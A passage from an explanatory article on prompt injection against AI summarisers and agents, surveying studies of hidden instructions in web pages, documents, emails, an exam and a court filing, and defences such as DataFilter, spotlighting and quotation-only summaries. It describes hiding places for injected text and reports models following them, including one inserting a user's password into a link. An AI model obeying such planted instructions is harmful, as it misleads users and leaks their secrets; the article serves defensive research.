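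The count is a lower bound, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge, because the search could find only known phrases, mainly in English. This also affects one of their main conclusions, that 99% of the injections are direct attempts to replace the model's task rather than subtle persuasion. The search phrases were largely of the direct kind, so the search would have missed most subtle attempts. A website can also show an instruction only to visitors it recognises as AI systems, and an archive like Common Crawl would not capture it.

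### The same page in four formats

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether these instructions work. They randomly chose 100 distinct instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

| Format | What the model receives | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error | Followed, leaving out errors |
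|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | The source code and the HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The errors occurred because source code is much longer than the text it contains, and some pages were too long for a model to process. A model that produces no summary can't follow an instruction, so the errors make HTML and raw responses look safer than they are.

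Excluding the failed runs changes the figures only slightly, but the remaining runs may come from models that were harder to mislead. Small models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, and long inputs affected them most. Even if the failed runs on raw responses had followed the instruction at that rate, the overall rate would be just over 2%, well below the figure for plain text.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the markup. HTML shows when a sentence is in a comment or in an element that the browser won't display, which suggests that it is not part of the article. Without the markup, the sentence is an ordinary line of text between two paragraphs, and the model has only the wording to indicate whether it belongs there.

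However, the four formats may not have contained the same instructions. Text taken from a page's HTML can't include anything from the HTTP headers, and programs that extract text usually drop comments too. If half of the 100 instructions were lost, the models followed 7.8% of those that remained in the plain text. This would strengthen the conclusion, because the raw responses contained all the instructions and had the lowest rate. The snapshot result is harder to interpret, because a snapshot may leave out hidden text, so the low rate could mean that there was often nothing to follow.

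Length may also matter. One sentence is a much smaller part of a long HTML file than of a short text, so it may have less influence for that reason alone. A test could separate these explanations by adding harmless markup to the plain text until it is as long as the HTML, using only markup that gives no clue to what the browser hides.

The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the instructions in 25.1% of their runs, and the three small models did so in 4.8%. Models followed an instruction in 81 runs, including six in which they had also identified it as an attack. In one of those six, the model switched to German, as the page demanded, and in another it returned the requested output along with a warning about the page.

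A model's warning about an embedded instruction is only more generated text, so writing it doesn't remove the instruction from the sequence or stop the attention heads from using it. Gemini's note about fan fiction in the SMeL Test had a similarly limited effect on its summary. An operator who wants a warning to protect the user therefore needs a separate program that withholds the summary when the warning appears.

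### Instructions written for the test

Attackers who know that a model will be summarising can be much more successful than the websites in that survey. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built 141 pairs of web pages, each with one clean page and one containing a hidden instruction. They gave the models both the HTML and the visible text and asked for a one-paragraph summary. The instruction influenced Llama 4 Scout's summary in 41 of 140 cases (29%) and Gemma 9B's in 22 (16%).

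In one example, the page's description contained an instruction to write in the style of a pirate. The summary was still about customer reviews, but it opened with a pirate's greeting. Every success came from four of the eight hiding places: page descriptions, comments, transparent text and, in two cases, scripts. Image descriptions, labels for screen readers, encoded text and sections hidden from display produced none. Verma and Yadav assigned the hiding places at random, so the number of successes from each place doesn't show its exact success rate.

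In 2025, Lian and colleagues tested seven services by uploading Word files through each service's normal website. Each file contained one instruction, labelled as if it came from the system, in the middle of ordinary text. The user asked only for a summary or something equally simple.

| What the instruction asked for | Services that complied |
|---|---|
| A fake error message instead of a summary | Grok 3, DeepSeek R1, Kimi |
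| An unrelated sentence instead of a summary | Grok 3, DeepSeek R1, Kimi |
| A recommendation to visit another website | The same three and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A description of the document as outdated and useless | The same four and Perplexity |

Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT with GPT-4o resisted all four. The table gives one result for each combination, but Kimi sometimes responded differently to identical tests, so small differences between services mean little. In another test, the instruction asked for secrets from earlier in the conversation. Grok 3 took a password that the user had typed and put it into a link in its answer. If the user had clicked the link, anyone who controlled the linked website would have received the password.

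These instructions must have succeeded so much more often than the ones on real websites partly because of what they asked for. Many of the real ones demand random numbers or endless repetition, which is very different from a summary, whereas a model can write in another style or judge the document harshly while still summarising it. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the request for a negative description worked on the most services, five of the seven, while only three produced the fake error message or the unrelated sentence.

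The test pages may also have made the attack easier. One summary in Verma and Yadav's study described the customer reviews on a page as nonsensical business jargon, so the hidden instruction may have been the clearest sentence in the input. A real page has meaningful text for the model to summarise instead. The studies also used different models, and newer models may resist more of these attacks.

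The rates from real websites are therefore a poor guide to how well a determined attacker would do. Because very few web pages contain instructions to the model, the rates from purpose-written tests don't tell us much about how often an ordinary summary goes wrong either.

Prompt injections are more common where their author has more to gain. According to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, a study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in about 1% of them. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web addresses in Common Crawl.

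### Emails, exam questions and a court filing

An attacker can easily reach an email summariser, because anyone can send a message to a known address. In July 2025, according to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, text in a zero-size font made an email assistant's summary show a false security alert. The user would see the alert in the assistant's answer rather than in a stranger's message.

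In 2026, the security company Permiso tested Microsoft Copilot with emails that contained instructions to the model. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) reports that these emails could change Copilot's output in Outlook's summaries, in Outlook's side panel and in Teams, which was the most vulnerable. Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the instructions. Staff trained to distrust unexpected emails may still trust a summary from their own company's assistant.

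Criminals have started to send such messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each email had a harmful attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an assistant present the message as genuine or urgent. Another email, with an invoice, contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how many people received these emails or whether any assistant complied.

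A university exam provides better evidence that hidden instructions work outside a security test. In an online question about the Industrial Revolution, Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, hid a line asking AI systems to mention Madagascar. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026) reports that 32 of his 35 students mentioned it in their answers. Nobody knows which models they used, and the task was to write an essay, not a summary. But the students probably pasted the question into an assistant without noticing the extra line, as someone might do with a contract they wanted summarised.

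Search Engine Journal reports that a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut in July 2026 used tiny white text in a motion to ask any AI model that processed it to agree with the filing. The court sanctioned him. If the other side's lawyers or a court clerk had used an assistant to summarise the motion, the summary might have favoured the plaintiff, and comparing it with the printed pages would not have revealed why.

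The same article mentions 31 companies that Microsoft caught using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant self-promoting instructions in assistants' memories. Such a button can supply the request as well as the document. Separating the request from the document would then offer little protection, because the hostile instruction arrives as part of the user's request.

An assistant that can act on what it reads has more ways to cause harm. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent with access to Gmail. Manus warned about a hidden instruction, but the researchers found that it had already been trying to follow the instruction when a separate safeguard intervened. When they disguised code in an unusual notation, Manus ran the code first and warned the user afterwards. The company behind Manus has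 since fixed this flaw.

### Removing instructions before the model reads them

An application that can't keep a model from following instructions in a document can try to delete them first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, DataFilter, to do this in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. It receives the user's request and the document, and reproduces the document without the injected instructions. The main model receives only this cleaned version of the document.

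DataFilter therefore copies text without a copy switch. Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B and about 19,000 examples, each pairing a request with a text. They inserted requests from other examples at the beginning, middle or end of the text and trained the model to reproduce the original text. They also included clean texts so that the model would learn to leave them unchanged.

After deleting an instruction, early versions of the model sometimes invented a continuation of the text and sometimes repeated the text without stopping, both typical problems with copying. To prevent invented continuations, Wang and colleagues cut some training texts off early and taught the model to stop where they ended. To prevent the repetition, they gave the model a new end marker.

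They tested DataFilter on collections of tasks for language models and agents. The attack rates below are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | No defence | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the strongest attacks in three collections | over 40% | 2.2% |
| Hand-written attacks aimed at the filter, with GPT-4o | 72.2% | 1.0% |
| Automated attacks that adapt to the defence | 100% | 83% |
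| Agent tasks completed when nobody attacks, with GPT-4o | 81.4% | 79.4% |

In the automated attacks, a strong language model repeatedly rewrote the instruction and kept the versions that worked best. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which defence was in place, an assumption they call unrealistic but useful as a worst case. Some of the successful instructions were worded as a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter is therefore useful against common attacks, but it gives little protection against someone with enough time, computing power and knowledge of the system.

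Filtering adds little to the price or time of a task. With GPT-5.1, it added 3.7% to the price and 4.0% to the time. With GPT-4o, it added 17.5% to the time, but this was only about half a second. These estimates come from agent tasks, and a long report would take longer because the filter has to write out the entire document.

Nobody seems to have tested DataFilter on summaries of web pages. The filter uses the user's request to decide which commands belong in the text. An earlier version that wasn't given the request stopped every attack in one of the collections, but it did so by deleting harmless commands too. "Summarise this page" gives the filter almost no information about which commands belong, so it might remove steps from a recipe or warnings from a safety notice.

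The other problem is that the filter may copy the document inaccurately. Wen and colleagues found that even frontier models make mistakes when they copy long, repetitive texts. A filter based on a much smaller model could change a figure in a price list, and the main model would then summarise the wrong figure faithfully. A simple program could prevent this by comparing the filtered text with the original and accepting only deletions. In PromptArmor, a rival method that Wang and colleagues tested, a model identifies the instruction and a program deletes it, so the document isn't rewritten. But PromptArmor let through 5.9% of attacks on average and reduced the share of completed tasks more than DataFilter did.

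A search system can also drop entire pages. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 hostile pages reached the top five search results, and a filter removed 83 of them. But the experiment couldn't show that this prevented any harm, because the two small models did not clearly follow a single instruction even without the filter. Some instructions were to write text in a cipher, and a few answers that first looked like successful attacks did not contain the cipher. The models may have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted, so their low attack rate is not evidence that they would resist instructions they could carry out.

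### Showing the model what a reader would see

The results for the four page formats suggest giving the model the HTML or a snapshot instead of plain text, because these formats preserve the clues. However, HTML takes more processing and causes errors on long pages. Another option is to open the page in a browser and pass on only the text a person can see. About 87% of the injections in the survey were invisible, so this would remove most of them without judging what they mean.

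Removing hidden text would sometimes remove useful text too, such as image descriptions or sections that open when a reader clicks on them. It also does nothing against an instruction in plain view, such as one in a reader's comment below an article. The documents in Lian and colleagues' tests used no formatting tricks to hide instructions.

Developers can also use spotlighting, which means putting special marks around the document and telling the model to ignore any instructions between them. When Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, the success rate of the strongest attack on agents fell only from 42.5% to 30.9%. *PARSE* (2026) points out that such marks don't help the model when an instruction imitates the language of the document. In a medical report, for example, a planted recommendation may look just like a doctor's. Paraphrasing the document removes suspicious formatting, but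 it also changes genuine recommendations. Safety classifiers can miss an instruction that sounds professional.

### Summaries made only of quotations

Another approach restricts the summary to sentences copied from the document, so a hidden instruction can't make the model invent a security alert, change its style or add a link containing the user's password. No published experiment seems to have measured how well this works against prompt injection.

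A program has to enforce the rule, because a model that obeys a hidden instruction may also disregard the rule. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested instructions that forbade a model to produce certain kinds of output, such as code. The instructions held in all four tests where the user attacked the model directly, but worked inconsistently when the attack came from outside content.

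The most secure design would not let the model write any words. The application numbers the page's visible sentences, the model returns a list of numbers, and a program prints the corresponding sentences. If a page has 30 visible sentences and the summary has three, the model can choose among 4,060 combinations, all made up of sentences that a visitor to the page could read.

*Robustness via Referencing* (2025) describes a related method in which the model has to state which numbered line contains the instruction it is carrying out, and a program discards any answer that refers to a line in the document. This method depends on the model naming the right line, whereas a program that uses quotations doesn't need the model to report which instruction it followed.

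Quotations have to be whole sentences. If the model could select words or short phrases, it could assemble a new claim from them, as copying networks have done by accident. A quoted sentence can still mislead when its qualification is in the next sentence. Quotation also can't translate a text, simplify it or combine several sources. This is a smaller loss for news articles like those in CNN/Daily Mail than for XSum, where a summary needs its own wording.

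The rule also can't keep out a planted sentence that is visible. The sender of an email can write that the reader's account is in danger, and the program will accept this as a quotation. Printing the sentence in quotation marks with the sender's name at least shows the reader that the warning comes from the email and not from the assistant.

Biased selection is harder to prevent. Suppose a hotel's page has eight negative reviews and two positive ones, and a hidden line asks for a favourable summary. The model can obey by quoting only the two positive reviews. Both quotations are exact and their origin is clear, but the summary misrepresents the page. The same method could keep a warning out of a summary of a medicine leaflet, or a penalty clause out of a summary of a contract.

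Removing invisible text first would defeat the hidden line in this example, but not the same request in a visible review. To help detect the bias, the application could print how many reviews the page has and how many are negative, provided it takes these counts from star ratings and not from the same model. It could also leave the choice of sentences to a program that can't follow instructions, such as one that ranks sentences by how many words they share with the rest of the page. An author could still influence that ranking by choosing words carefully, but a request for a favourable summary would have no more effect on it than any other sentence with the same words.
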